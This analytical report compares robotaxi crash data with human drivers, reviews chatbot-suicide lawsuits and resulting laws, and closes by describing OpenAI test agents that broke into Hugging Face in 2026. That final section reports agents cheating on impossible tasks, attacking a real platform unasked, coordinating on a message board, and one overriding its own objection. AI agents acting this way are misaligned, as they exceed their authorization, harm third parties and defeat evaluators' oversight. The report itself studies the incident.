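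Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that even a reliable average safety figure would not settle whether the public accepts robotaxis. After each shocking crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and they will give the car no credit for crashes it prevented elsewhere. Koopman lists five failings in the Cruise case: the car sped up towards a pedestrian, did not respond to the collision in the next lane, braked late, did not call the emergency services, and drove on with a person underneath. A human driver might have made any of the first four mistakes, but no reasonable driver would have driven on, and Koopman expects people to find that the hardest to forgive.

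This is mainly a prediction about the public. Koopman still considers average safety a minimum requirement and accepts that most people overrate their own driving. The prediction fits the experiments in which participants blamed whichever driver they thought should have avoided the crash.

However, using the same standard to decide whether to allow robotaxis could lead to many deaths. Koopman imagines robotaxis that reduce road deaths from 40,000 to 40 a year, but all 40 deaths are horrific and no human driver would have caused them. Banning these cars because of those 40 deaths would mean 39,960 more deaths a year, and Koopman allows that the benefit might justify keeping the cars. People also apply the standard only to robotaxis. The driver of the Nissan hit the woman without braking and then fled, which a careful driver would not have done, but people do not treat such crashes as a reason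 to take human drivers off the road.

The objection that suspending self-driving cars leads to more deaths is weak in the case of Cruise in 2023. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.06 deaths over the five million miles Cruise's cars drove. So even if Cruise's cars could never have killed anyone, suspending them for some months would have led to far less than one extra death on average. A long delay to the whole technology could lead to many more, but Waymo was still operating its cars.

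Judging a crash by what a careful driver would have done is a good way to find faults. In this case it identifies the flaw in the collision software, which Cruise's collision rate had not revealed and which its engineers fixed within about a month. But the same test is poorly suited to deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road, because that depends on how many people they kill and injure compared with the drivers they replace.

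## Waymo's crash record and California's freeway ban, 2025–2026

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about fifty times as far as Cruise's cars had driven when one dragged a pedestrian. That is enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, at least on injuries, and their injury rate is far lower. Yet in November 2026, California barred them from its freeways because of a series of incidents that had injured nobody.

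### Injury crashes

The largest set of figures comes from Waymo itself, which compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
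| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report all of theirs.

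Without that last adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of the crash reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It excluded minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

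The results varied between cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and different years. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards busy districts, which probably raises the benchmark crash rate and may explain part of the gap.

IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer theirs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids needing mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's, although this method can't produce a crash rate.

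*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the advantage does not come merely from comparing new cars with old ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

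Reliable crash rates can also show differences between companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed much more often. The data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but Cruise's result is at odds with its claim to be safer than human ride-hail drivers.

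Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. Many are "blame-free", meaning that another driver hit a Waymo that was doing nothing illegal. Leaving these crashes out could make Waymo's cars look safer than they are, even if it seems fairer to the company. A car that brakes abruptly for no good reason can cause a collision for which the driver behind gets the blame. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement in the table, as one would expect if some of its braking surprised people. Even so, Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do.

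Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out untouched vehicles too. If a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and hits a van, Waymo does not count the crash. This makes the two sets of data comparable, but it misses some of the harm that a robotaxi could cause by driving awkwardly.

Waymo can't exclude drunk and exhausted drivers from the human average, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This matters little to a regulator, who has to estimate how the cars would change the current level of injuries, but more to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a friend who drives well.

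### Why deaths need more miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). The fleet must drive far enough that this chance would be only 5 per cent if it were exactly as deadly as human drivers. Setting e^(−*rm*) = 0.05 gives *m* = 3.0/*r*.

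Waymo has driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, companies have reported two deaths in crashes involving self-driving vehicles since federal reporting began in 2021. If both crashes involved Waymo cars, the distance needed would rise to 578 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three deaths on average in 271 million miles, and a 43 per cent chance of two or fewer.

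This test is stricter than it looks because the human rate counts each death once, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash its cars are in, even if a speeding driver hit one of them. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates, and it does not report deaths separately.

The indirect evidence is encouraging. Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, against an expected 58. By the usual formula, 3 crashes are consistent with an underlying average of 0.6 to 8.8, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But a company's own simulation is weaker evidence than miles on the road, and inferring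 fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is roughly the same for robotaxis as for human drivers. That assumption might be wrong if robotaxis avoid nearly all ordinary crashes but have a rare fault that kills people.

Actual driving should answer the question fairly soon. Total mileage grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would pass 578 million around the end of 2027. More deaths would delay the answer.

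### Failures that an average hides

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. No car hit anyone, but police issued 12 citations over the following weeks. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

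Waymo's crash rate could not have revealed this fault. The company calculates the rate over all the miles it has driven, more than 170 million by the end of 2025, so a bad release that runs for two months hardly changes it. Even hitting a child would have added only one crash to the total. Police officers and Waymo's own engineers found the problem by watching how the cars behaved around buses.

Crash rates also don't measure how often the cars block traffic. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

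In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The crash was a much more natural focusing event than a power cut, and both NHTSA and the NTSB began investigations, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In May Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven into flooded roads.

These failures have little in common with the crashes that people cause by drinking, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars can be much better than people at avoiding the usual causes of injury, yet worse at things that almost every driver can do. A low injury rate is good evidence that the unfamiliar failures have not yet done much harm, but it provides little evidence about a failure that began last month.

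### California's rules of April 2026

Until 2026, the California DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. It had done this to two companies: Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider in 2021, and Cruise. When it wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to agree.

Rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it place targeted restrictions on autonomous vehicle companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The department can also restrict operating hours or types of road, or require a person in the car. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the fault.

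Companies must now prepare a safety case for their hardware, software and operations, and submit a description of it, covering 14 areas, for the DMV to evaluate. They must also test in stages. An ordinary car has to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before its developer can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before carrying the public. For autonomous heavy trucks, which the rules allow on California's roads for the first time, each stage is 500,000 miles.

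The mileage requirement can't show that a car is safe. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, an average driver would be in about 0.2 injury crashes over 50,000 miles, so even a car several times as dangerous could easily finish a stage without one. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the company's safety case, and it sees only part of that. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company need only describe how its evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. The errors in BAE's safety case for the Nimrod would have been hard to find from a description, because they were in the details of individual hazards.

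The reporting rules are stronger. Companies must report how many miles they drive in California, information that IIHS complained was missing nationally. They must also report system failures and every "immobilization", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. Companies that are still testing must report hard braking as well. In return, the DMV dropped its requirement to report "disengagements", when a car left autonomous mode. Many of these were routine or precautionary, and the department concluded that counting them gave no meaningful insight into safety.

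Police officers can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thinks the car put people in danger. The California State Assembly points out that the rules attach no penalty to a notice, do not require police to send the DMV a copy, and give officers no clear way to check that the notice arrived. The state therefore relies on companies to forward notices about their own cars, even though it had suspended Cruise partly for failing to tell it what a car had done.

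Several of these provisions respond to earlier incidents. According to the legislators' briefing, the new restrictions mirror the fleet cut that Cruise accepted voluntarily. The rules require reports of immobilizations because the DMV had been learning of stalled cars only from social media and the news. The briefing cites rear-end collisions and a federal investigation into Cruise's braking as background for the hard-braking reports. Another rule, which requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, comes from a 2024 law passed after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials.

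Work on the last rule began before the power cut of December 2025. By then the law was more than a year old, and the DMV's draft of April 2025 had already defined an immobilization. The power cut showed that the rules were needed, but it did not prompt them. Other provisions are less tied to any single event. The DMV cites engineering practice and comments on its drafts as its reasons for ending disengagement reports and for its final definition of a safety case.

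California took about two and a half years after the Cruise crash to finish its rules, a slow response to public anger but faster than Britain's after Piper Alpha. The delay gave the DMV time to turn an improvised bargain with one company into a general power, which it then needed within seven months.

### Closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking closed lanes.

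NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that sometimes did not recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software meant to correct both problems. It began to return to freeways on 25 June. In late July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on the restart.

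The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars were in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to pass them, briefly driving on the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it, and a video spread widely.

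The DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway on 11 November and made the order public on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and that the traffic-break incident had also contributed to the order. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November, while KQED puts both in the week of the order. By either account, the department acted within a week of the filmed incident.

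### Was the order an overreaction?

None of these incidents caused an injury or a collision. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents" and has pointed to its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. Some passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will take a car with a human driver, who is on average more likely to injure someone. The video also illustrates the availability heuristic, because people remember a car dodging the police more easily than a low crash rate. The DMV could have tried a narrower restriction, such as banning freeway trips only during the hours when crews usually close lanes.

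Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers excludes freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them. Its record on city streets is some evidence that its cars drive well in general, but a car that handles junctions well may still misread a line of cones at 65 mph.

The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were so few incidents. Waymo's cars had been in at least 24 closed-lane incidents since April. If each had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, that chance could be as high as 12 per cent and still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with no collisions in 24 incidents. At a rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, a 12 per cent chance would mean about one collision a month. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can detect people and vehicles in their way. But several cars often entered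 the same closure, so the incidents were not independent, and the upper limit should be higher than 12 per cent.

The strongest justification for the order was that Waymo's repairs had failed. After the May incidents, the company identified a cause, changed the software and declared the fault remedied. Further incidents after the repair showed that the company had not fully understood the fault, so its assurance that the next repair would work deserved less trust. Like the near miss at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, these incidents were strong evidence that a more serious accident could happen.

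Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April and stopped it in May because of the same fault, so the DMV's order was not much stricter than the company's own measures. The order's main effect was that Waymo could no longer decide when to return to freeways.

The ban does little harm to safety, as was true of Cruise's suspension, even though Waymo drives much more. Human drivers cause about one death per 80 million miles, and Waymo's entire fleet, across all roads and cities, took about five months to drive that far in early 2026. California's freeway trips are only part of that mileage, so a ban lasting a few months would lead to well under one additional expected death, even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone. A ban on night trips alone would have done even less harm, but it would not have covered the traffic break, whose timing could not have been predicted.

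"Imminent hazard" is a strong phrase for a danger that had existed since April. Comparing Waymo's rate of closed-lane incidents per freeway mile with that of human drivers would show whether the phrase was justified. People drive into roadworks too, and if they did so as often as Waymo's cars, the order would be harder to defend. However, a human driver's mistake usually puts one car in a closure, whereas seven Waymos made the same mistake on the same day. As the fleet grows, a shared fault will send more cars into each closure.

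### A narrower order than in 2023

The DMV's order bars Waymo's driverless cars only from freeways, whereas Cruise lost its permission to run any driverless car in California and never got it back. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing. The company can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend the whole service or negotiate a voluntary limit.

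The new powers only partly explain the difference. Unlike Cruise's car, Waymo's cars had injured nobody in these incidents, and the DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. A regulator can limit its order to a specific fault if it trusts the company's account of it.

Waymo went further than the order required and paused driverless freeway trips in all five US areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of November it had also issued two recalls, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped, a fault much like the one with school buses. Waymo had corrected the fault before filing the recall.

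The other recall concerns the closed lanes. As of 30 November 2026, Waymo was still working on a repair, and its only remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways. The DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction, but will do so when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

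## Chatbots, suicides and the companion-chatbot laws

Regulators can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the company counts both its crashes and its miles. A chatbot company knows how many people use its product, but it seldom learns which of them have died or whether the chatbot made any difference. When bereaved parents began suing these companies in 2024, legislators had detailed accounts of a few deaths but no data on how common such deaths were, and the first laws followed within a year.

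### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, since spring 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* reports her claim that a character had drawn him into sexualised conversations. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she also alleged that the program passed itself off as a real person and a lover, and that his mental health declined soon after he began using it.

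The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, to the extent that the harm came from its design rather than from ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). No jury had ruled on the allegations.

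Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an account by their lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, says he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as a confidant. In the complaint, his parents allege that the chatbot affirmed his darkest thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, which they say OpenAI built to keep people engaged and released too soon.

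OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages but never ended the conversation.

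These numbers are compatible, because a reply telling someone to call a crisis line may itself mention suicide. The 1,275 could therefore include many of the replies that OpenAI cites in its defence. The important evidence is what the other replies said and what came just before and after them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the family quoted the chats selectively. The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

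Other families have since sued. In early 2026 a California court combined some of these cases into one proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the motion to combine them were about deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding included 33 cases, one of them from the family of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter law on defective products. Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI does not bind the California court.

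State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states did on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. That claim is in one respect easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can show that a company misled people without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death.

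### From lawsuits to laws

New York passed the first of the new laws in May 2025, and it took effect that November. It covers "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship. California's bill, SB 243, was introduced in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. It was already far along in the legislature when the Raines filed their suit on 26 August.

On 2 September OpenAI published plans for the next 120 days, which included stronger protections for teenagers and routing some distressed users to a more careful model (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Garcia (2025) and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee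 on 16 September, and OpenAI introduced parental controls before the end of the month. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, 48 days after the Raine suit.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom objected that the bill was so broad that it might effectively ban minors from using these products. Any general-purpose chatbot can produce a harmful reply in some conversation, so a company could hardly have promised that its chatbot never would.

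On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Character.AI announced the next day that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, which went further than California's new law required. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply its teenage settings to people who had not given their age.

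In March 2026 the legislatures of Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws of their own, both due to take effect in January 2027. Washington's law also restricts techniques that make minors emotionally dependent on a chatbot, a complaint made in most of the lawsuits.

The sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The Raine case drew national attention to the problem when California already had a nearly finished bill to address it, so the case probably affected the law's timing more than its content.

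### Rules modelled on the cases

Many of the provisions closely resemble what the two families alleged.

| Provision | Law or bill | Closest allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for suicidal users, with referral to crisis services | New York, California | Chatbot did not get the boy help (Garcia, Raine) |
| Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | New York; California for known minors | Character posed as a real person (Garcia) |
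| Limits on sexual content for minors | California | Sexualised conversations (Garcia) |
| Age checks and a ban for minors | GUARD Act | Companies let minors use the products without enough protection (Garcia, Raine) |
| No encouragement of drug use or disordered eating | AB 1064 (vetoed) | None in either case |
| Yearly report on crisis referrals | California, from July 2027 | None in either case |

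The reminders suit the Garcia case much better than the Raine case. A boy who believes he is talking to a real person might be helped by learning otherwise, but the Raines' allegations would be just as serious if their son always knew that ChatGPT was software. Reminders might also deepen a lonely person's distress by telling them that their only confidant is not real, as the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the communication scholar Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026. Nobody has shown how often this happens, or that the reminders protect anyone.

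In the United States, a crisis referral usually directs the user to the 988 crisis line, which anyone can call or text. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help over 100 times, and his parents allege that it also helped him plan his death. If both claims are true, a law requiring only referrals would not have changed much. California's law also requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content.

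AB 1064 addressed drug use and eating disorders without a famous case to prompt it, though there was other evidence of a problem. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about such subjects. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT usually gave warnings, but produced detailed and dangerous advice once the researchers said it was for a presentation or a school project. The group was looking for failures, so its results show that they were possible but not how common they were.

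The laws also focus on minors, although most of the people who died in the early California cases were adults. The crisis protocols in New York and California cover adults too, but the age limits, parental controls and sexual-content rules protect only minors. Parents who have lost a child make powerful witnesses, and legislators face less objection to restricting chatbot use by minors than by adults.

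### Deaths among 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure is alarming, but it measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. It is also uncertain, as the company warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter such estimates, because software that looks for something rare will wrongly flag many people. If the true share were 0.10 per cent and the software flagged all of those users, wrongly flagging just one in 2,000 of the others would raise the reported share to 0.15 per cent.

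Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The global suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 200 a day.

Many of those people would also have discussed their plans with the chatbot. If the 1.2 million users flagged in a typical week died by suicide at 50 times the world rate, or 450 per 100,000 a year, there would be 5,400 deaths among them each year. The assumed rate is close to the 484 per 100,000 that Chung and colleagues found in 2017 when they pooled studies of people discharged from psychiatric hospitals. Even without any influence from the chatbot, then, thousands of grieving families could open the chat history and find a conversation about suicide.

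By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 per cent, it would cause 720 additional deaths a year, far more than the number in all the lawsuits. Nobody could detect this increase from the total, because nobody knows what rate to expect among its users, who differ from the world population in age, country and health. Changing the assumed rate from 9 to 10 per 100,000 adds 8,000 expected deaths, more than a 10 per cent increase in risk would add. A reduction of 720 suicides a year would be just as hard to detect. So neither the number of deaths among users nor the number of lawsuits can show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

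### Evidence that could show an effect

The usual way to find out whether chatbots affect suicide risk is to compare similar people who do and don't use them. But people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who confide in one may already be lonelier or more depressed. Suicide is also so rare that an ordinary randomised trial is much too small to measure the effect.

Researchers have therefore measured less extreme outcomes. In the best-known trial, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders four weeks' access to Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell considerably more in the Therabot group. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but the people on the waiting list had no human therapist or other substitute. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times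 over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct a bad reply. Commercial companion chatbots are not built for therapy, and no clinician reads most of their conversations.

A trial of ChatGPT itself was less encouraging. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions and conversation topics for four weeks. The participants who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial could not measure whether using one was better or worse than using none.

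Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3 per cent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Surveys miss users who have died, and wrongful-death suits cover only those users, so each gives a one-sided picture.

Product updates offer a better opportunity, because a company that cannot update everyone at once can choose at random who gets the new version first and compare the two groups. If users died by suicide at the world rate, the company would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in suicides. If it included only people at 50 times that rate, it would need about 330,000 in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for either study. It would be harder to match accounts to death records without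 exposing people's most private conversations, and a company could hardly withhold an update for a year if it believed the update would save lives. Emergency visits for self-harm are much more common than deaths, so counting them would produce a result sooner.

OpenAI's reported results so far cover changes in the chatbot's replies. The company estimated that its October 2025 update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in real use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77 to 91 per cent. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the improvement is large, and it probably matters because so many people are involved. If just 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people flagged each week received a dangerous reply,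 that would be 12,000 people.

Researchers outside the companies have also tested chatbots' replies. A RAND team led by Ryan McBain asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times. The chatbots generally declined to answer the most dangerous questions, but Fortune reports that their answers to less extreme ones were inconsistent. Single-question tests also don't capture the relationships that the families describe developing over months.

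Transcripts can reveal that kind of failure. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that the software meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. A later update, which OpenAI says is meant to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, addresses the same weakness. Finding these faults did not require a suicide rate, just as Cruise's engineers did not need a crash rate to find theirs. A transcript is much weaker evidence about whether a particular person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

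### Legislating before the evidence exists

A legislator could reasonably act without waiting for a study of deaths. If a crisis protocol prevented one in every 1,000 suicides among ChatGPT's users, it would save about 72 lives a year, but even the trial with 17 million people in each group would almost certainly miss the effect. If every rule required such proof, governments could never require a cheap precaution that worked. When a measure costs little and takes nothing useful away from users, transcripts that show a fault the measure would plausibly correct should be enough to justify it.

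That argument is weaker for a ban, because a ban also removes whatever help the chatbots give. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in late 2025 that about 13 per cent had used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent had found it helpful. That doesn't show that the chatbots made them safer, and some of them might have talked to a parent or a counsellor instead. But others would have talked to nobody, and a ban that caused 72 deaths a year would be as hard to detect as a protocol that prevented 72. Supporters of the GUARD Act reply that teenagers managed without these products until a few years ago, and that companies should have to prove them safe before offering them to children. This is a fair argument against companion characters designed to act as friends or lovers, but it is less convincing for general chatbots, which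 teenagers also use for schoolwork.

Laws can also help produce the missing evidence, most of which the companies hold. In its orders, the FTC asked companies how they measure harm to children, and from July 2027 California will require them to report a yearly count of crisis referrals. That count will be hard to interpret on its own, because referrals could rise if more users are in distress, if the company gains users, or if its software gets better at detecting distress. The law does not require companies to report how many people used the chatbot or what happened to those it referred.

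## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. The break-in injured no one and did little lasting damage, but within weeks people were citing it in arguments about whether governments should slow AI development. The evidence is unusually detailed because the agents' written reasoning survived and OpenAI let outside researchers read it.

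### What the agents did

Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the break-in with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill that OpenAI began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those later joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

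Many of these agents were given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to check their method too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

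Some agents refused to take part. Another reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO".

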